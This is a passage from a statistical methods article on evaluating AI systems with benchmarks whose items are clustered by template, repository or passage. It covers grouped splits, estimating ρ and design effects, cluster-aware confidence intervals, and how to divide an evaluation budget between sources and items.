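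The split can also change which features look best. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted the success of coding agents from a language model's ratings of each task, from embeddings, or from both. On random held-out tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the combination did best, with an AUC of 0.763 against 0.743 for the ratings alone. When all of SWE-bench Pro was held out, the ratings alone did best, with 0.696 against 0.674 for the combination. The order changed in the same way on GSO, a benchmark on making software run faster. The margins are small, and the evidence comes from only two benchmarks. Neither test held out whole repositories within a benchmark, although that would be the most relevant test for predicting results on a new software project.

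### Which level to group by

Grouping by the wrong unit is an easy mistake, as Qiu found with GSM-Symbolic. Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot part of the benchmark and used the rest to check predictions based on that estimate. The first analysis split the templates separately within each of three difficulty levels, so no template was in both parts. But each of the 100 seed questions has a template at each of the first two levels, and half also have one at the third. A seed question could therefore be in the pilot at one level and in the held-out part at another.

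Qiu then repeated the analysis with a split by seed question. In the table, pass@1 is a system's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@16 is its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

| | Split within difficulty levels | Split by seed question |
|---|---|---|
| Seed questions in the pilot | 32–37 | 15 |
| Seed questions on both sides | 28–37 | 0 |
| ρ for pass@1 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
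| ρ for pass@16 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for pass@16, 20 templates | 87% | 85% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for pass@16, 10 templates | 80% | 76% |

The leak made no practical difference to pass@1. For pass@16, the first split made the intervals look slightly better than they were. The fall in ρ from 0.42 to 0.28 is weak evidence that the leak mattered, because the second pilot also had fewer than half as many seed questions. When Qiu used a clean pilot with 24 seed questions, ρ was 0.42 again. The estimates also varied widely between splits, with 90% falling between 0.09 and 0.58 for the first method and between 0.00 and 0.61 for the second. The better reason for splitting by seed question is that it rules out the leak with almost no drawback.

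An analyst should generally group by whatever will be new when someone uses the predictions. They can hold out single variants to predict results on new wordings of known problems, but they must hold out seed questions to predict results on new problems, and whole subjects to predict results on new subjects. Qiu recommends first fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, then grouping by the sources that still vary between samples.

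Related items are not always labelled as such. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted probes to a language model's vocabulary, where "dog" and "Dog" are separate entries that a random split can put on different sides. It therefore repeated its analysis with all forms of a word kept on the same side. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) held out one of eight types of social situation at a time. It also analysed Chinese and English versions separately, since a probe could otherwise train on a translation of a test item.

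A grouped split reveals a misleading shortcut but does not stop a model from learning it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to predict language learners' proficiency levels from their writing. Exams often set different topics at different levels, so a probe could recognize the topic instead of the level. Holding out a whole collection of texts lowers the score of a probe that relies on topic, but the probe still learns the shortcut from the other collections.

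### Sources from pretraining

Splitting the data after pretraining cannot remove what a system learned from a source during pretraining, when its developers trained it on a huge body of text and code. Suppose a team fine-tunes a coding system on six public repositories and tests it on six others. The split keeps the test repositories out of fine-tuning, but the pretraining data may have included all 12.

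*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested how much such familiarity matters by changing how repositories look, including their naming conventions and structure. On 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, agents explored the altered repositories more but had similar final results. The pattern was different on SWE-bench Verified, and the paper concludes that familiar names and structures may partly explain success on the usual SWE-bench tasks. Added difficulty is a less likely explanation for the difference, since the changes did not reduce success on the newer tasks.

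Sources that were never public, or that appeared after the system's training cutoff, are a better safeguard. If new tasks come from an old repository, their solutions can't have been in the training data, but the rest of the code may have been.

### The objection that grouped splits are too pessimistic

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that blocked splits overestimate a map's error because they test the map only in places far from any data, whereas many places on a real map are close to a sampled point.

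Wadoux and colleagues tested this with a map of forest biomass in a part of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km. Since they had a value for every square kilometre, they could calculate the true error of any prediction. They drew 500 locations, fitted a random forest to 28 environmental variables, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling plans. Ordinary random cross-validation gave nearly the right error when the locations were spread across the area, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Two spatial methods overestimated the error in both cases. They expected that leaving out whole clusters would also overestimate it, but did not test this.

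They recommend checking the map against a random sample of places from the whole area. If the places are drawn independently, the estimate of its accuracy is unbiased even when nearby places are similar. Similarly, a company with 50 repositories could test a coding system on a random selection of past tasks from all 50, without a split. Most benchmark users cannot do this, because the tasks they care about are in the future or belong to someone else.

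Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the simulation with two more sampling plans, including one where the map covered a region with no samples. They conclude that random splits suit areas with samples throughout, that spatial splits suit new regions, and that most maps fall between these cases. They recommend choosing the split so that the distances between test points and fitting data resemble those between places on the map and the samples. This gave reliable results except in the new region, where even the spatial split gave overly optimistic results.

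For benchmarks, the corresponding distinction is between known and new sources. If a team will fine-tune a system on its own repositories and then use it on those, holding out whole repositories underestimates the system's success rate. Holding out random tasks overestimates it if the team will use the system on other projects. If both uses matter, the evaluator can estimate success rates separately for known and new repositories and weight them by expected use.

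Suppose the coding system solves 60% of the 47 test tasks from a known repository and 40% of the 62 from new ones, for an overall score of 49%. A team that expects to do 90% of its work in known repositories should predict a score of 58%, and one that works only on new projects should predict 40%. The result for the entirely new region suggests that even 40% could be too high if the new projects are very different from the test repositories.

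Wadoux and colleagues were concerned with the size of the error, not with choosing between candidate models. If a split raises every candidate's error by the same amount, the best one still ranks first. But a split can change which model ranks first. In the temperature example from Adin and colleagues, one model was better at filling gaps and the other at long forecasts, and each split was suited to one of those tasks.

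### Comparing two score-predicting models

The original result about joint scoring applies directly to statistical models that predict benchmark scores, because the analyst refits them and they can give a probability for a whole set of marks. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of two such models better predicts a coding agent's results on new repositories. The comparison could go as follows:

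1. Group the tasks by repository, since the predictions are for new repositories.
2. Give each model a random effect for the repository. In the model of Ge and colleagues, the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the difficulty predicted from the task's features. Given these two numbers, the results on different tasks are independent, so joint and pointwise scores would be the same. A repository effect allows all the tasks in a repository to be harder or easier than predicted. If the data include several agents, each task also needs its own effect, because an unexpectedly hard task is hard for all of them.
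3. Leave out one repository and refit both models to the rest. This includes any choice of features or settings, which would otherwise leak information about the omitted repository.
4. Calculate the probability that each model gives to all the marks in the omitted repository together, averaging over the possible values of its effect, and take the logarithm.
5. Subtract one model's log score from the other's to get the difference δ_k for repository k. Repeat this for all K repositories and add up the differences. The model with the higher total wins.

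To judge how clear the result is, the analyst can use the version of the Z ratio that Cooper and colleagues applied to their real data:

Z = Σ_k δ_k / √[ K/(K − 1) × Σ_k (δ_k − δ̄)² ]

Here δ̄ is the average difference. The formula assumes that there are many differences and that they are not strongly correlated, so a result from the 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified would be only approximate. A reading benchmark with hundreds of passages would be more suitable.

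The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, distinguish two ways to calculate the probability of a cluster's results. The conditional likelihood uses an estimate of that cluster's own effect, so it suits predictions for new items from known clusters. The marginal likelihood averages over all the effects a cluster might have, so it suits predictions for new clusters. Users often don't notice which one their software calculates. Stan users typically get the conditional version, while Mplus users get the marginal one. In two real examples, the two versions could lead to very different conclusions.

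Merkle and colleagues also showed that WAIC, which Luettgau and colleagues used on GAIA, corresponds to leaving out single observations when it uses the conditional likelihood and whole clusters when it uses the marginal likelihood. If refitting the models many times is impractical, an analyst can therefore use the marginal version to approximate leaving out whole clusters.

This example shows what joint scoring adds when each answer is marked right or wrong. Suppose an AI system answers each question correctly with probability 0.9 on the easy half of passages and 0.3 on the hard half. Each passage has five questions, one of which requires an inference. Model A correctly predicts the same probabilities for this question as for the others, but Model B wrongly predicts 0.8 on easy passages and 0.2 on hard ones. Their predictions for the other four questions are the same.

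With pointwise scoring, A assigns a 60% chance to a right answer on the inference question and B assigns 50%, so a wrong answer always lowers A's score relative to B's by 0.22. With joint scoring, the drop depends on the other four answers. It is 0.66 if they are all right, because the passage is then almost certainly easy, and only 0.13 if they are all wrong, because the passage is then almost certainly hard.

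Over all possible patterns of marks, the Z ratio for one passage is 0.101 with pointwise scoring and 0.124 with joint scoring. On 200 passages, B would wrongly win about 8% of the time with pointwise scoring and 4% with joint scoring. Pointwise scoring would need about 49% more passages to make as few mistakes as joint scoring. These figures treat both models as already fitted, so errors in the estimated probabilities could reduce joint scoring's advantage.

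As with the exam marks, the advantage also depends on where the models disagree. For example, if they disagreed only about the effect of a passage's length, joint scoring would probably help very little when all passages have the same number of questions.

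## How strongly items depend on each other in real benchmarks

The effect of clustering on a benchmark depends on ρ, which evaluators seldom publish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found that none of the nine public safety disclosures it examined reported how strongly results on related prompts depended on each other. The most thorough measurements come from Qiu, who estimated ρ from one set of results and checked whether that estimate predicted the noise in another.

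### Templates and repositories

For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu took 20 variants of each of the 250 templates and had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems, using 16 of the 64 attempts at each. The number of templates varied, but the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same. The table gives the standard deviation of the average score over 1,000 draws, and how often two kinds of nominal 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool of problems.

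| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation | Coverage, items treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All four evaluations need the same number of answers, but the last is more than three times as noisy as the first. The interval that assumes independent items stays about 13.5 points wide in all four, because it depends only on the spread of the item scores, which hardly changes.

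The value of ρ was about 0.74, so a system that can solve one variant of a template can usually solve the others. This figure comes from one small system and describes averages over 16 attempts. With one attempt per problem, ρ would be lower, because luck would add variance within each template.

Tasks from the same code repository have much less in common. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out systems that solved fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the tasks. The median share of variance between repositories was 0.034, and the middle half of the systems ranged from 0.024 to 0.049. Much of this was because some repositories have harder tasks. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, measured by how many of the other systems solved each task, the median fell to 0.012.

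SWE-bench Verified has an average of about 42 tasks per repository, so even a ρ of 0.034 gives it a design effect of 2.4. For a claim about new repositories, its 500 tasks are therefore equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and probably fewer because the repositories differ so much in size.

### When the pool of sources is small

Qiu wanted to predict how much noisier a score becomes when an evaluator draws the same number of problems from fewer sources. The usual design effect assumes an endless supply of sources, but a benchmark has only so many. Suppose the evaluator draws t of the T available sources and V of the N items from each. The variance of the average score around the score for the whole pool is then

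Var = (1 − t/T) σ_b² / t + (1 − V/N) σ_i² / (tV) + σ_a² / (tV)

As before, σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_i² is the variance between items from the same source, and σ_a² is the variance due to chance differences between attempts. The factors 1 − t/T and 1 − V/N are finite-population corrections.

On GSM-Symbolic, the correction matters most for the baseline evaluation. The data Qiu held out for checking had 85 templates at each of the first two difficulty levels and 40 at the third. An evaluation with 100 templates uses 40, 30 and 30 of them, so the correction removes about half of the variance between templates. With ten templates, it removes only about 5%. Leaving out the correction therefore overstates the noise in the baseline and understates the increase from it.

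The table compares predicted and measured increases in standard deviation. Each number is a multiple of the baseline standard deviation, which is for 100 templates in GSM-Symbolic and 40 randomly chosen tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Problems drawn from | Predicted without the correction | Predicted with the correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 templates | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
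| GSM-Symbolic, 20 templates | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 repositories | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 repositories | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 repositories | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 repository | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Without the correction, the predictions are 13–21% too low for GSM-Symbolic and 25–35% too high for SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, the evaluations with few repositories are the ones that sample most of the pool, because only ten repositories have at least five tasks. An evaluator who takes five tasks from each of eight repositories has covered most of those ten. The resulting score is slightly less noisy than a score on 40 random tasks, because each repository's share varies in a random draw.

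These are medians, and single predictions were less accurate. On GSM-Symbolic, errors ranged from −13% to +16%, depending on which questions Qiu used to estimate ρ. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical increase for the other 119, and results from three predicted it nearly as well. But individual systems varied, and with two repositories, the middle half of systems had increases between 1.13 and 1.37.

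Choosing repositories with equal probability also made the average score 3 to 4 points lower than the score on all 500 tasks. Reweighting the results by task difficulty removed most of this bias. It also cut the standard deviation to about 5.5 points however many repositories were chosen, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks without reweighting.

The correction for sources is appropriate when a team runs 40 tasks to save the cost of running all 500, but not when the team makes a claim about other repositories.

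### Too few clusters

The cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

The last two figures follow from resampling whole repositories. When all the tasks come from one repository, every resample contains that repository, so the interval has no width. With two, a resample contains either one repository twice or each once. An interval based on percentiles then runs from one repository's average to the other's. It contains the true score only if one average is too high and the other too low, which happens about half the time. Treating the 40 tasks from a single repository as independent gave 83% coverage, far better than resampling repositories, which is meant to account for clustering.

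The ten GSM-Symbolic templates covered three difficulty levels, with three or four templates at each. On average, resampling three templates underestimates the variance between them by a third, and resampling four underestimates it by a quarter.

Adjusting for the small number of clusters helps, but it can make the interval very wide. For a simple average of ten cluster results, the degrees-of-freedom adjustment used in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* extends the interval 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. For two clusters, it extends the interval 12.7 standard errors to each side, which is usually too wide to be useful. Resampling the items within each cluster as well does not always work either. In that paper's simulations, where each cluster was one person's texts, it made the intervals too wide when each person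 had written only a few texts.

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the standard error for independent items by √[1 + (V − 1)ρ], where V is again the number of items per source. With ten templates, the independent-items standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. No finite-population correction is needed here, because the independent-items standard error also assumes an unlimited supply of items. For pass@1 (success in a single attempt), multiplying by this factor raised coverage to 93–98% in the concentrated GSM-Symbolic evaluations and to 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

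It did not work for pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts). With ten templates, a larger pilot of 24 seed questions instead of 15 raised coverage only from 76% to 82%. Sixteen attempts at a problem give only one yes-or-no pass@16 result, so the pilot contains little information about how that result varies between sources.

The outside estimate of ρ also has to come from a similar situation. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic to test whether a system's ρ holds for new questions, and SWE-bench to test whether ρ holds for new systems on the same tasks. Neither test supports using one system's ρ on GSM-Symbolic to plan another system's evaluation.

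### A grouping that predicts noise without being a source

MATH-500 has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty. Each simulated evaluation used all the problems from 12 cells. With a ρ of 0.40 for the cells, the formula predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times the baseline, and the measured figure was 2.87 times. Widening the intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

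The noise came from the changing mix of problems, so it is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks. An evaluation that happened to include many hard cells got a low score. When Qiu kept the mix of cells the same in every draw, the simple intervals that assume independent items had 99% coverage.

The design effect predicts extra noise for any grouping that explains some of the variance, as long as the groups vary from one draw to the next. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that items resemble each other because they share a source, so Qiu advises fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels before measuring ρ.

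### Checking a reported correlation of 0.9

The highest published ρ comes from *DiagnosticIQ*, whose main questions ask which maintenance action best fits a fault. It has 5,180 such questions generated from 118 rules, or about 45 per rule. The average ρ across the systems tested is 0.896, which implies a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

This value does not fit the paper's other results. If a system gets 75% of questions right, the variance of its score on a single question is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. With 45 independent questions per rule, the average scores on different rules would have a standard deviation of √(0.1875 / 45), or 0.065. The observed standard deviation averaged 0.222, 3.4 times as large. The square of that ratio is the design effect, about 12, and solving 1 + 44ρ = 12 gives ρ = 0.25.

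A ρ of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 0.41 between rules. Systems would then get nearly every rule completely right or completely wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of rule-system pairs. The paper's confidence intervals based on rules are also only 3.2 times as wide as those based on questions, which implies a design effect of about 10. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 450 than to 130.

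The paper may have calculated the reliability of a rule's average score, which is also called an intraclass correlation. If that reliability was 0.896, ρ for single questions would be about 0.16 and the design effect about 8, much closer to the other results.

The mistake does not affect the paper's comparison of the top two systems, because that comparison does not use ρ. A paired test that treats the questions as independent gives t = 1.43 (p = 0.15), and one that uses a single average per rule gives t = 0.66 (p = 0.51). According to an appendix, the leader has a small but statistically distinguishable advantage, but this claim is based on a bootstrap of individual questions. The main text corrects it, because the bootstrap should have resampled rules.

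### Correlations across benchmarks

Versions of the same question form another kind of cluster. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to questions from eight well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. It divided the variance of each system's marks into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. The variance between versions was at most about half of the total, so ρ for versions of one question was at least about 0.5. Each system answered each version only once, so the variance between versions may include some chance variation in the system's answers.

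The next table combines these figures with rough values of ρ implied by Miller's standard errors. Those values are based on the assumption that all clusters in a benchmark are the same size. If sizes vary a lot, the true ρ is probably lower.

| Benchmark | Shared source | Items per source | ρ for one system's score | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (Qiu) | template | 20 | 0.74 | 15 |
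| DROP (from Miller) | passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| *Brittlebench* | original question | varies | 0.5 or more | varies |
| MGSM (from Miller) | translated problem | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| *DiagnosticIQ*, recalculated | rule | 45 | 0.25 | 12 |
| RACE-H (from Miller) | passage | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Qiu) | repository | 42 | 0.034 | at least 2.4 |

The type of source is only a rough guide to ρ. DROP and RACE-H both consist of questions about passages, but ρ is six times as high for DROP. Also, ρ alone doesn't determine how much an evaluator underestimates the variance by ignoring the clusters. RACE-H has a higher ρ than SWE-bench but a lower design effect, because it has few questions per passage.

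### The correlation that matters for comparisons

Each value in the table describes one system's score. A comparison of two systems depends on the ρ of their paired differences, which can be much lower. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of clustered data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

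Direct measurements for paired differences are rare, but the two tests in *DiagnosticIQ* allow a rough estimate. The top two systems on individual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 0.81 points apart. Dividing this gap by t = 1.43 gives a standard error of 0.57 points. When every rule counts equally, the gap is 0.86 points and t = 0.66, which gives a standard error of 1.30 points. The second error is 2.3 times the first, so the design effect is about 5 and ρ is about 0.1. Pairing has removed more than half of the correlation in the individual scores.

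*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* provides the best direct evidence, from nine pairs of closely ranked systems on MMLU-Pro. With subjects as clusters, the median ρ of the paired differences was 0.001 and the highest was 0.036. Even values this small can have a large effect on the variance, because each subject has about 859 questions on average.

Clustering mattered little for pairs of very similar systems and a lot for pairs with different strengths, which the median doesn't show. In five of the nine pairs, the two systems' scores had a correlation of at least 0.75, so they mostly got the same questions right, and the ρ of their paired differences was at most 0.001. In the other four pairs, the correlation between the systems was between 0.45 and 0.58, and ρ was between 0.003 and 0.036, with design effects from 3.5 to 31.5. People choosing between products from different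 companies are more likely to be comparing systems with different strengths.

The paper also reports how many questions each comparison would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. The benchmark was too small for four of the nine pairs when questions were treated as independent, and for six when the calculation accounted for clustering by subject, which is necessary for generalizing to other subjects. Detecting the 6.6-point gap between the fourth- and fifth-place systems would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, more than the benchmark's 12,032.

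As with MATH-500, the result depended on how the questions were grouped. When the paper grouped them by difficulty, the benchmark was too small for all nine pairs. With random groups, it was again too small for four. But nobody samples a benchmark by difficulty quartile, so the difficulty result doesn't justify wider error bars.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well language models propose research ideas, found a milder effect. Four systems each wrote a proposal for each of 200 sets of background literature, which gave six pairwise comparisons per set and 1,200 in all. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons made the confidence intervals for the systems' ratings 11–27% wider, which corresponds to design effects of about 1.2 to 1.6. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so ignoring the clusters would not have changed the conclusion.

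There seems to be no published ρ for paired differences on SWE-bench. Qiu's difficulty-adjusted estimate of 0.012 may be a better guide than 0.034, since a task's difficulty is mostly the same for both systems. Wang's online table, which covers 150 systems on SWE-bench Verified, gives a typical standard error of 1.9 points for the gap between two systems. Wang notes that a correction for clusters might be needed but does not make one. With ρ = 0.012 and an average of 42 tasks per repository, the standard error would be 2.3 points, or more if the calculation allowed for the repositories' very unequal sizes.

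### Measuring it from public results

Anyone with the marks of two systems on every item can estimate ρ for their differences. When all k clusters have m items, the calculation is as follows:

1. Subtract B's mark from A's on each item, and group the differences by source.
2. Calculate the variance of the k cluster averages and multiply it by m. Call the result M_b.
3. Calculate the variance of the differences within each cluster, dividing by m − 1, and average these variances over the clusters. Call the result M_w.
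4. Estimate ρ as (M_b − M_w) / [M_b + (m − 1)M_w].

In the earlier example with five questions on each of 20 passages, M_b would be about 0.55 and M_w about 0.175, which gives ρ = 0.375 / 1.25 = 0.3. With only 20 passages, a single estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. It can also be negative when the true value is near zero, as it was for two of the MMLU-Pro pairs.

The data for such calculations already exist. The SWE-bench leaderboard publishes results for each task, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) used them to assemble an almost complete table of results for 19 coding agents on all 500 tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 systems to over 160,000 items. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a larger collection that covers 2,273 benchmarks, but it doesn't require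 results for single items. The records must also identify the source of each item to be useful here.

Adding more systems would not make up for having few sources. The 129 systems in Qiu's SWE-bench data form more than 8,000 pairs, which could show how much ρ varies between pairs, but every estimate would depend on the same 12 repositories. A reading benchmark with hundreds of passages would give a much more reliable estimate of ρ for each pair.

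### How many items to take from each source

A benchmark's makers can use ρ to decide how to divide a budget between new sources and more items per source. Suppose that a new source costs C, each item costs c, and the makers can afford k sources with m items each. The total cost is k(C + cm), and the variance is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / k. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

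m = √[ (C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ ]

Rounded to whole items, this gives the following numbers per source:

| ρ | New source costs the same as an item | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 18 | 57 |

If a benchmark will mainly compare systems, its makers should use the ρ of paired differences to choose the number of items per source. This usually gives a higher number than the ρ of single scores. If they have no estimate of ρ for differences, they can treat the number based on single scores as a cautious minimum.

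Some benchmarks have far more items per source than is optimal under this formula. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and a ρ of 0.54 for single scores. Sixteen questions per passage would be the best choice for measuring one system's score only if a new passage cost about 300 times as much as a new question. RACE-H, with 3.3 questions per passage and a ρ of 0.09, is close to the best choice if a passage costs about the same as a question. If passages cost more than that, more questions per passage would be better.

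Evaluators who run only part of a benchmark face the same decision, and for them using another source often takes no extra work. Qiu considers a team that wants to keep the standard deviation of a 100-problem GSM-Symbolic score at or below 4 points. Two variants from each of 50 templates would achieve this, with a predicted standard deviation of 3.9. With only 20 templates, the standard deviation would stay above 6 points however many variants the team used.
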